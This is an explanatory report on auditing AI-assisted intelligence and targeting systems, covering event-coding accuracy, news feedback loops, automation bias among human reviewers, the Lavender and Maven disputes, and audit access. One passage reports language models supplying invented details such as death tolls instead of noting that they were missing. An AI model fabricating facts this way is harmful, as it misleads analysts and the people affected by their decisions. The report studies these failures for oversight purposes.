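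Merging reports of the same event is also difficult. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, using material for the Global Terrorism Database. Experts sorted 500 documents from February 2022 into 371 sets, one for each event. The database's existing method, which compares words, reproduced 12 of these sets exactly. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, reproduced 203 once the researchers had split news digests into separate stories, a large improvement that still left 45% of the sets wrong. A more cautious method, which compared the meaning of whole documents, made fewer false matches but found only about half of the documents that belonged together. Merging too little inflates the score of a heavily covered incident, while merging too much can turn two attacks in the same district into one.

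### How accurate the coding is

In the best-known test of the older systems, Wang and colleagues compared daily counts of protests in Latin America from GDELT and ICEWS with a hand-coded dataset made by MITRE, an American non-profit. GDELT's correlation with the hand-coded data was 0.222 and that of ICEWS was 0.229, where 1 would mean that two counts rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation between the two automatic systems was also low, at 0.317. Agreement was better for weekly or monthly counts, and during large upheavals such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014.

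The researchers also checked whether the protests were real. GDELT had recorded 431,549 protest events up to July 2014, and 344,481 of these had a working link to an article. The researchers filtered these down to 113,932 unique records that were very likely to be about current protests, and found that only 49.5% referred to actual ones. Of all the working links, 21% pointed to a true protest event. Press summaries of the 21% figure can mislead because the calculation removed duplicates, so a second article about a real protest counted against GDELT. For ICEWS, about 80% of the records that passed a keyword filter were protests.

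These figures describe systems from a decade ago. They give readers a reason to distrust old GDELT counts, but little evidence about classifiers or language models in use today.

Newer systems still leave gaps. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) started with 2.23 million POLECAT records and kept about 556,000 after removing those with no actor, or with one actor and no recipient. Some of the discarded records may be valid, since a protest needn't be aimed at anyone in particular. But an alert that depends on who did what to whom can use only about a quarter of the database.

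He and colleagues tested four language models on 1,033 political events in 15 categories. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of true cases found, and averaged it across the categories. An old dictionary coder scored 0.463. The language models averaged 0.457 when given only the category names, and 0.633 when given detailed definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. A specialised system built around a hand-made decision tree scored 0.824, much higher than any of them.

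Then the researchers reversed the order of the entries in the codebook without changing the wording of any definition. This changed 21.2% of the answers in a sample of 312 events. Overall accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that about one event in five had changed labels. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the order. The test is easy enough to run that an agency has no good reason to guess how sensitive its own model is.

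Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested six models against ACLED's labels for 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. The four general-purpose models matched the labels about 65% to 79% of the time in Nigeria and 62% to 70% in Cameroon. Two models that the researchers had trained further on 81,104 African events from ACLED reached 94% to 97%. The comparison favors these two models because they were trained on ACLED's own event descriptions and tested on more of them, so raw news stories would be a harder test.

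The errors were systematic. One general model, Gemma, labelled up to 18.29% of battles as violence against civilians and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. In Nigeria, another model, Mistral, recognised violence against civilians 22.5 percentage points less often in events involving state forces than in events involving other armed groups. It showed no significant difference in Cameroon, so finding no bias in one country does not rule it out in another. Adding a phrase that made one side sound illegitimate changed up to 66.7% of answers in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria, but had almost no effect on the two specially trained models.

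Muki and Owolabi also report bias in the trained models, but their evidence for it is weaker. In Nigeria, one of these models applied the label "violence against civilians" 30.7 percentage points less often to events involving state forces. But its miss and false alarm rates were nearly the same for both groups, so most of the gap probably reflects how often ACLED itself applied the label to each group.

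The human labels used to score these systems are also uncertain. Halterman and colleagues trained a classifier on a hand-coded dataset of political violence in Pakistan, and it matched the human label for 73% of 1,996 events. They estimate that well-trained human coders score 70% to 80%, which is comparable, but the classifier had the advantage of reading the coders' short summaries instead of the original articles. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that the available data have only one label per event. When the classifier disagrees with that label, the data can't show whether it made a mistake or whether two people would also have disagreed.

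### Violence that the news does not record

Even a perfectly coded database would omit an attack that no outlet covers. Northeastern University quotes David Lazer, who worked on the *Science* study, making this point about all the databases the team examined.

Missing events are a bigger problem when they are not missing at random. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, used a military dataset from the period of the American military presence in Afghanistan that contains almost all insurgent attacks there, and checked which ones had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence in the news data, but this effect disappeared in the military data. A model trained on the news data could therefore learn to predict more attacks in areas with phone coverage,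 mostly because attacks there are more likely to be reported.

Weidmann also proposed a test that needs no military data. News outlets will cover an attack that kills twenty people wherever it happens, so an effect caused by differences in reporting should shrink as attacks become deadlier. He applied this test to an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa and found that the effect did shrink.

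*Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* reaches a milder conclusion. It examined African events from 2008 to 2010 and found that access to communications improved reporting only very slightly. But it measured how precisely reports dated an event, so it can't count the attacks that nobody reported, which should concern an auditor most.

Datasets also gain and lose sources, and ACLED publishes a list of these changes. In June 2025 it lost a partner that had contributed to about 65% of its events in Benin. That month, a new local network in Somalia raised the weekly event count there by about 50%. A ranking system that flags sudden changes could have reported calm in Benin and a crisis in Somalia even if the fighting had not changed.

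### When an alert produces its own evidence

News also creates a feedback loop that can run within hours, faster than the one that comes from retraining. Suppose one local website reports troops near a border. The software raises an alert, an analyst passes it on, and the foreign ministry issues a statement of concern. Twenty-five outlets cover the statement and repeat the original claim. The software now counts 26 articles instead of one, and it may also code the statement as a new hostile event between the two countries. Thirty websites then use language models to reword the story, which gets it past any filter that looks for copied text.

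The score has risen from 1 to 56, but the agency still has only one source, a website. If the website was wrong, everything that followed is wrong too. The analyst's click on the alert may also become a label in the next round of training.

Official statements need particular care even when no alert prompted them. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg model a government that decides whether to admit killing civilians, expecting that a human rights group may investigate. In their model, the government's disclosures and the group's investigations affect each other. An admission that follows a group's report may therefore add little independent confirmation, and a government's silence is poor evidence that nothing happened.

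An agency's own reports can also feed the loop. If software writes a report from the 56 articles and stores it in the agency's archive, the next model that searches the archive will retrieve it as if it were a 57th source, with an official heading. How often any of this happens isn't publicly known.

### What the CIA has said about machine-written reports

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes his prediction that "AI co-workers" will be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which draws on Politico, these assistants would draft assessments, check findings and identify trends.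 The agency tested 300 AI projects in the past year. Ellis said people would continue to make the important decisions.

All of this comes from one official. Neither outlet names the subject of the report or the model that wrote it, or explains what "without human involvement" covered. It could mean that nobody edited the text, that nobody chose the subject, or that nobody checked the report before it reached a reader. The third would be far more serious than the first. Ellis's assurance about important decisions doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because deciding what to include in a report is itself an important decision.

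Halterman and colleagues acknowledge money from the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds, so the agency helped pay for a learned system that codes world news. According to Schrodt's slides, US government users can read the underlying articles. Neither source shows whether analysts receive alerts from POLECAT or act on them.

Gu and colleagues found that when an article left out a detail such as the number of casualties, most of the models they tested recognised the gap only about a quarter of the time and otherwise supplied an answer. The models were still useful under supervision, since experts who could accept or reject their suggestions worked 25% faster. In a report without human authors, an invented death toll would look the same as a real one, so an inspector should ask the agency to link every factual claim to the passage that supports it, and then check a sample of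 the links.

### Tracing an alert to its sources

The auditor should take a sample of perhaps 100 alerts and trace every article behind each one to where it got its facts. She should count eyewitnesses, original documents and reporters on the scene as sources, and group the articles that repeat each one. She should list articles published after the alert separately, because the alert may have caused them. The agency can still use an alert that rests on a single source as a lead, but the screen should show "1 source" instead of, for example, "56 articles".

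This requires the original text. POLECAT's public files leave it out because of copyright, although Halterman and colleagues note that a record's date, actors and place are usually enough to find the article in a news archive. An oversight body should insist that the agency keep the articles, since websites change and disappear.

### Testing across languages and regions

The auditor can write a report of an invented attack, have native speakers put it into English, Hausa, Urdu and Spanish, and run all four versions through the system. If only the English version produces an alert, the fault lies in the system's translation or in a later step that can't handle translated text. She can also keep the language the same and change the location or the name of the armed group.

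An audit should report results for real events separately for each region. Halterman and colleagues tried to place events from the Pakistani dataset in the correct province. Calculated from their published counts, accuracy was about 60% overall but only 25% for Azad Jammu and Kashmir. An alert system that used those locations would be close to useless for that region, and the overall figure would not show this. Some errors arose because the summaries gave too little information, which is also common in short news reports.

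To separate changes in the world from changes in the sources, she can rerun the past year using only outlets that the system monitored throughout. If an apparent crisis disappears in the rerun, adding a new source probably produced it. She can also use Weidmann's severity test. If two districts have very different numbers of recorded small attacks but similar numbers of attacks that killed many people, the difference probably lies in the reporting.

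### Reading what the system ranked low

An auditor can find missed news by reading the reports that the system didn't show, whereas finding missed couriers would require examining the phones of thousands of innocent people. If the system takes in 50,000 reports a day and shows twenty, she can draw 500 at random from the rest and give them to experienced analysts. At two minutes each, this takes about 17 hours. If she mixes in some of the reports that the system did show and hides the scores, the analysts can't assume that everything in the pile is unimportant.

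Suppose they find five reports that should have been on the screen. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 500 such reports a day, with a 95% interval from roughly 160 to 1,160. Several may concern the same incident, so she should merge them before saying how many events the system missed. Even so, the agency would have learned that twenty places are far too few or that the ranking is poor. Comparing the five reports with the twenty the system chose would help it tell which.

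The sample has to include material that was never scored, such as reports the crime filter removed, reports in languages the system doesn't translate, and text after the point where the software stopped processing a report. Each group needs its own sample, because a single sample from 50,000 reports might include only two or three in a minor language.

Reading rejected articles will never reveal an attack that no outlet reported. To find such attacks, the auditor needs records that don't come from the news, such as hospital admissions, satellite images of burned villages or a military log like the one Weidmann used. An intelligence agency often has such records already and can check what share of the incidents in them reached the news system.

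## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Most rules for systems that flag phones, passengers or news reports rely on a person to check each flag before anyone acts on it. EU law requires this check for passengers, and the Israeli military says its regulations require it for people its software identifies as possible targets. When targets are rare, most flags can be wrong, so the check may be an innocent person's only protection against a search, a wiretap or worse.

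### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a model built to identify couriers flags a phone, and an analyst must decide whether the agency should start reading its messages. She needs evidence the model did not use, such as the owner's employment record. A map of the phone's journeys adds nothing new, because the model has already scored them.

The reviewer also needs time to open that record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too heavily on a system's advice.

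The reviewer must have the authority to refuse, and refusing should be no harder for her than approving. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a two-page form, a tired analyst will approve. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information. But if her managers only ask about the couriers she let go, accountability will make her more likely to approve everything.

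Finally, the analyst needs to know how often the system is wrong at its current threshold, and in what ways. If she has heard only that the model is "99.99% accurate", she will start by trusting its flags, even if nine in ten are false and she would doubt them if she knew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations among the possible remedies for over-reliance, and adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. An analyst who sees only correct flags in her first week may stop checking them.

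### A wrong flag and a wrong criterion

Even careful reviewers can miss a pattern of mistakes because they see one case at a time. If a model flags 1,000 phones in a week, including 60 that belong to taxi drivers, and 30 analysts share the work, each analyst sees about two taxi drivers. The analysts could correctly clear all 60 without noticing that the model treats driving a taxi as a sign of being a courier, and the model would flag 60 more the next week.

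An agency needs people to review the targeting criteria as well as individual files. To review the criteria, it can have analysts record a reason each time they reject one of the system's recommendations, count the reasons each month, and give the totals to someone who can change the features or the threshold. That person will miss errors that only an individual file reveals, such as a phone whose owner gave it to his brother last week. An auditor should therefore ask for separate records of each kind of review.

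### How many hours the checks take

Simple arithmetic often shows whether a review can be serious. This table assumes 1,000 flags a day and reviewers who can each concentrate on files for six hours:

| Time per flag | Total hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 84 |

If 12 reviewers each spend six hours a day on flags, they can review 144 flags a day at 30 minutes each. If the system produces 1,000 a day, the agency can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold for flagging, or cut the review time to about four minutes per flag. An agency is likely to end up with the last option because it needs no one's approval. An auditor can estimate the time available per flag from a staff list and a count of flags, before looking at any cases.

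### Experiments with good and bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject such advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, an adviser recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

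People switched their answers in 23% of rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching can be the right choice, as when someone drops a wrong answer after good advice. Their statistical models also explain very little of the variation (R² is 0.02 for the overall model), so an agency could not pick good reviewers by asking what they know about AI.

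In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

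These percentages make both groups look more resistant than they were, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. In an analysis limited to wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. These are the rates that matter to a security agency, because they estimate how often a mistaken flag would persuade someone.

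The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That would be a serious problem in a real targeting cell, but the figure is doubtful. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If the count does cover all those rounds, the 45% includes people who already had the right answer and kept it.

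Cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. An agency that tells its analysts a system is "extensively tested" might therefore increase agreement without improving decisions, which is a reason to give them the measured error rate instead.

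The results conflict on what protects people from a system's mistakes. Background in AI mattered in the nine-country study but had no significant effect in the 2026 analysis of wrong advice, which used a much smaller sample and did not test for a nonlinear effect. Being a West Point cadet did matter, but people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were volunteers, had scored 77% when practicing, against the public's 52%, and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training made the difference.

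Reviewers can also trust the system more in some cases than in others. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no evidence that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice from either source more often when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

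Selective adherence could bias the results of a fair model. If reviewers approve 90% of flags on men with Arabic names and 60% of equally weak flags on other men, the final list is biased even though the model flagged both groups at the same rate.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that police have followed incorrect advice from algorithms they were supposed to oversee, even though they were not ordered to follow it. American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but doing so typically makes the outcome worse.

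Military accidents have been attributed both to relying too much on automated systems and to rejecting their correct output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people in total, when the Patriot missile system's automated identification failed and operating practice favoured the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the researchers describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. An agency can't tell from this evidence which mistake its own reviewers make, so it has to test them.

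### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli military's Lavender software is the case where the quality of human review has mattered most. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four of the officers said it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

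The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to hear whether the voice was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, "apart from being a stamp of approval." A separate check of expected civilian deaths followed.

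On B.'s account, the voice check did use new evidence, but it could catch only one kind of error, a woman marked as a militant. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people marked were not militants, and 30 of those 100 were women. The check would remove the 30 women and leave 70 wrongly marked men among the remaining 970 people, or about 7%. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a target had given to someone else, such as a son or an older brother. The check would miss these mistakes whenever the new user was male.

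Multiplying the 10% error rate by 37,000 gives 3,700 people, a figure that appears in later press accounts. The calculation assumes that the rate stayed the same, but the officers' statements suggest it did not. B. said the army attacked "at a lower threshold" on days when it was short of targets, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted those workers as correct identifications. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each person could not discover a problem with the labels.

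The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In April 2024 it denied having any AI system that picks out terrorists or predicts who might be one (The Washington Times, 2024). In a longer statement, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. Under its procedures, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that attack. Nobody may rely solely on a person's presence in the database.

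Both accounts could be accurate, because much of the military's statement describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. The April denial is harder to reconcile with other evidence. +972 and Local Call obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold, though he also said people make the decisions. The AI Incident Database quotes an earlier statement, from November 2023, in which the military acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

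The 20-second figure is also disputed. B. was describing only his own work, although later accounts have presented the figure as an average for the whole army. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, say that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. If so, an auditor should pay less attention to the officer listening to voices and more to whoever decided that 90% was good enough.

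Outside researchers have since added detail but have not settled the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the Israeli tools using interviews, official statements and military material that appeared online, apparently by mistake. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their paper on Lavender, say that the system uses positive-unlabeled learning. This method trains a model on known members of a group and many people whose status is unknown, so it doesn't need examples of people confirmed to be outside the group. They credit journalists for some of what they know about the system's data, so their description is not fully independent of the press accounts.

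TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, published by Turkey's state broadcaster, summarises a later +972 investigation in openly partisan terms. It says that by August 2026 the Israeli military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had stood trial. It also says that when a strike killed someone the software had marked, the military recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, the records would show no mistakes among the marked people who were killed, and any later accuracy check based on them would be worthless.

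Both sides agree that Lavender exists, that it processes intelligence about individuals, and that analysts use it in finding targets. The number of people marked, the error rate and the length of the review still come from the officers' accounts. If the military kept logs, it could use them to check most of these claims, because they would show when an analyst opened each file, which records the analyst read and what the analyst decided.

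### American targeting in the war with Iran

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other machine learning to help find and identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They cite a March 2026 Bloomberg report that US Central Command then used Maven extensively against Iran. It reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

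Twenty people who spent 30 minutes on each target could check 480 in a twelve-hour shift if they did nothing else. The public figures don't include how many people checked targets in the Iran campaign or how long they took. Much of the time saved may have come from moving data faster, which would not necessarily shorten the review.

Press reports have also linked Claude, the language model made by the American company Anthropic, to the operations against Iran. Its reported use could mean anything from summarising documents to proposing or ranking targets. A summary might omit the only report that a building is now a clinic, and a ranking might put a target with weak evidence near the top of the list. An auditor would need different records to detect each error.

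Neither system's reported use proves that it caused a particular death. To prove that, an investigator would have to find out what the software produced for that strike, who saw it, what else they relied on, and whether they would have attacked without it. An official finding that a strike hit civilians because the intelligence was out of date would prove a targeting error, but it would not show whether a model had introduced the error, passed it on or played no part. The software could also contribute to a wrongful strike without making a mistake, by producing sound leads so quickly that nobody had time to check whether people had moved.

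### Safeguard or scapegoat

Human review stops some mistakes. In passenger screening, German officials rejected nearly six in ten automated cases. People can also weigh things that the software's designers left out. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them but does not account for nearby civilians.

Critics reply that human reviewers often have no real power over the process. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that reviewers may "rubber stamp" a decision because they lack time, context or skills, and that some follow the computer to limit their responsibility. The agency can then blame the reviewer who approved the flag, and the reviewer can blame the system that raised it.

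Wood proposes that people who use opaque systems should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs, and argues that this makes clear who is responsible for the result. The comparison also usefully implies that a handler must have trained with the dog, know its habits and be able to call it off. B., by his own account, worked under constant pressure to produce more targets and was not required to look at the evidence. It would be unfair to hold him solely responsible for Lavender's errors. Most of the responsibility would belong to those who chose the threshold, authorised officers to skip the evidence and pressed for more targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation instructs personnel, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault.

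Human review is still worth requiring, particularly before an irreversible search or strike. But an agency has no grounds for citing its reviewers as a safeguard if it has never measured how many wrong flags they catch.

### Planting errors

The most direct test is to give reviewers some flags that the auditor knows are wrong. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of bags. For a system that uses phone data to find couriers, the auditor could invent a delivery driver who travels like a courier and put his employment record in the file for the reviewer to find. She should also plant convincing cases of real couriers, because a reviewer who rejects every flag would otherwise get a perfect score.

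| Planted cases | Reviewers approve | Reviewers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 60 wrong flags | 15 | 45 |
| 40 sound flags | 36 | 4 |

The reviewers in this invented example caught 75% of the wrong flags, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%, and wrongly refused 10% of the sound ones. The auditor can also test for selective adherence by planting pairs of files that differ only in the person's name. The two files in each pair should go to different reviewers, because a reviewer who sees both will notice the match.

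The planted cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes. If they all contain obvious errors, such as a four-year-old listed as a courier, the test will overstate how many mistakes reviewers catch. The auditor must also ensure that no planted flag leads to action against anyone. For strikes, the test must be run in an exercise and never in a live queue, even though reviewers may take more care when they know it is an exercise.

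Planting errors may also improve the review, because reviewers who know that a few flags each week are deliberately false have a reason to keep opening the files. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Similarly, B. said that officers checked Lavender's output at first and stopped once it seemed to be "getting it right".

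### Hiding the score

In a blind second review, another analyst judges the same file without seeing the score or the first decision. The second analyst should also receive some unflagged cases whose records the agency may lawfully examine. Without them, the review is not fully blind, because the analyst knows that the system flagged everyone under review.

The auditor learns more if she decides at random which files show the score. Suppose reviewers approve 172 of 200 files with the score visible and 124 of 200 with it hidden. Seeing the score then raised approvals from 62% to 86%, a difference of 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 32. The score helped if follow-up shows that most of the extra people approved were couriers, but misled the reviewers if most were lorry drivers.

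An agency could make part of this test routine by using the method from the aircraft experiments. The reviewer records her own judgment before seeing the score and may then revise it. After a few months, the records would show how often each reviewer changes her judgment to match the score and, in cases where the truth later became known, whether she was right to change it. This method takes longer than showing her the score immediately, so managers will be tempted to drop it when the backlog grows.

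### Refusals and time

Refusal rates are the easiest figures to obtain. A very low rate can prove that a review is failing if the auditor knows roughly how many flags are wrong. If an independent check suggests that 300 of 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers refused 20, they caught at most 20 of the 300, or less than 7%. A high rate is much weaker evidence that the review works, because reviewers could be refusing correct flags, so the auditor should have investigators follow up a sample of both refused and approved flags.

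An auditor should find out what happens after a reviewer refuses to approve a target. If supervisors reverse half of the refusals, or the same phone returns to the queue each week until someone approves it, the reviewer's authority is only nominal. Interviewing reviewers without their managers present can reveal pressure that the records don't show.

Time records should show when the reviewer opened the file, which documents she looked at and when she decided. Total review time alone can mislead, since a file may stay open over lunch and a reviewer may need only ten seconds to refuse an obvious mistake. Records of approvals are more informative. If reviewers approved 800 of 1,000 flags without opening any document except the page with the score, they added no evidence to it.

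To learn how much time a proper check needs, the auditor can give reviewers planted files with randomly assigned time limits, such as one, five and thirty minutes. If reviewers catch 20% of the errors in one minute, 60% in five and 65% in thirty, five minutes is a sensible minimum for that kind of case, and 1,000 flags a day would need 14 reviewers. She should run some of these tests in the last hour of a night shift, because tired reviewers may be making the agency's real decisions then.

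## Auditing a secret system from outside

An auditor can plant false flags or measure how long reviewers take only if the agency cooperates. Journalists, researchers and members of parliament rarely get that cooperation, and even an inspector with legal powers may see only what the agency shows her. How much she can establish depends on how much access she has and whether she can tell that the system she examines is the one the agency uses.

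### Why agencies keep their criteria secret

The main argument for secrecy is that people who know the criteria can avoid meeting them. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes this argument about a lower-stakes case, public agencies that use language models to help score research proposals. Applicants who knew how the model scored would tailor their proposals to it instead of planning better research.

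Smugglers have more at stake. Suppose 40 of 100 smugglers pay cash and the cash-ticket rule catches 30 of those 40. If the agency publishes the rule and 25 of the 30 switch to cards, the rule catches only 5 and the agency has to look for a new pattern. Publishing criteria can also expose sources. If a published feature is "visited this house", the people in the house learn that someone is watching it.

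This is a good argument against publishing live criteria, but it does little to justify withholding them from an inspector with a security clearance, who can review them without revealing them to smugglers.

The harm from publishing targeting criteria varies, partly because some behaviour is hard to change. A courier who has to carry a message from Peshawar to Lahore must travel, whatever he knows about the model, and a smuggler who starts paying by card leaves a bank record. Organised groups can also learn some criteria without disclosure, by sending people with empty suitcases through an airport and noting who gets stopped. A woman stopped on her way to a funeral can't run such a test, so secrecy can leave her knowing less about the criteria than smugglers do.

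Agencies have the weakest case for hiding how many people they wrongly flag. A published miss rate of 80% might encourage smugglers, but they would learn little about how to avoid a search from the number of innocent people searched last year. Germany already publishes how many patterns its passenger unit runs and how many cases they produce, without revealing the patterns.

### Four kinds of access

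| Access | Checks it permits | What the auditor still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Comparing the stated purpose with the law; estimating review time from staff and flag counts; recalculating published error rates | What the model responds to |
| Queries to the system | Changing one input at a time; testing pairs of invented bookings; fitting a surrogate; sending the same report in several languages | Where the labels came from, and what happened to real people |
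| Logs and training data | Tracing labels; measuring precision from investigated flags; checking refusals and review times; retraining to look for feedback loops | Whether the agency's own model would produce an old flag again |
| Weights and feature code | Rerunning old flags; comparing versions on the same cases; changing activations inside a network | Whether the labels were right or the flags led to real targets |

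Access to the weights does not include the other kinds of access. An auditor who has only the weights and code can calculate the score of any booking she is given, but she cannot tell how many innocent people officers searched. If she must choose between the weights and code and the logs and training data, she should usually ask for the logs and training data, because they show most of the damage from a targeting system and she can use the data to train a rough copy of the model.

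### Why queries are not enough

Agencies may prefer to let an auditor query the system, since she can test any case she invents without taking anything away. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that query access is not enough. An auditor who sees only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately, and explanations based on outputs alone can mislead her. With the weights, she can calculate which small change to an input would raise its score most, and follow such changes towards a failure instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see other material, such as the model's documentation and training data.

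Access to the training data can reduce the guessing needed to find rare criteria. Suppose a model gives bad results for a combination of details that appears in one booking in 100,000. An auditor who tests 10,000 random bookings has less than a 10% chance of including one with that combination. She would need to test about 300,000 for a 95% chance, and she would then have to notice that the one odd result mattered. If the bad results come from a handful of mislabelled training examples, someone with the training data could find the problem much sooner.

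The agency controls an outside auditor's access to the system. It might limit her to 500 queries a day or connect her, perhaps by mistake, to a version that officers don't use. She can check for a different version by submitting old bookings and comparing the results with the scores officers received at the time, but she needs the logs of those scores to do it.

An agency could fairly object that a leaked copy of the model's weights would let smugglers practice evading it as often as they liked. The usual solution is to have the auditor work on the agency's premises. She can use a computer with no network connection and take her findings with her, but not any files.

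### What a public inventory tells an outsider

Most people can study a secret system only through published documents. American federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, a requirement that began with a 2020 executive order and later became law. The list leaves out national security systems such as the NSA's targeting tools, but it covers much of the border and immigration enforcement by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

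The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory had more than 200 entries, nearly 37% more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Much of the growth came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) describes two tools that an auditor of targeting criteria would want to examine. ELITE, made by Palantir, extracts addresses and builds "enforcement leads". The news site 404 Media obtained the user guide and reported that ELITE maps potential deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. The "Hurricane Score" predicts whether someone ICE supervises outside detention will fail to meet check-in requirements.

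Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the federal inventory for its short descriptions, which are typically one sentence long and rarely exceed a paragraph. A reader of the inventory learns that ICE uses such scores but can't judge them without the error rates, the thresholds and the source of the labels.

Entries for "high-impact" uses have to include more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI rules for federal agencies, calls a use high-impact if its output can be a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess and monitor its effects, and offer a way to appeal. OMB told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply by 3 April 2026.

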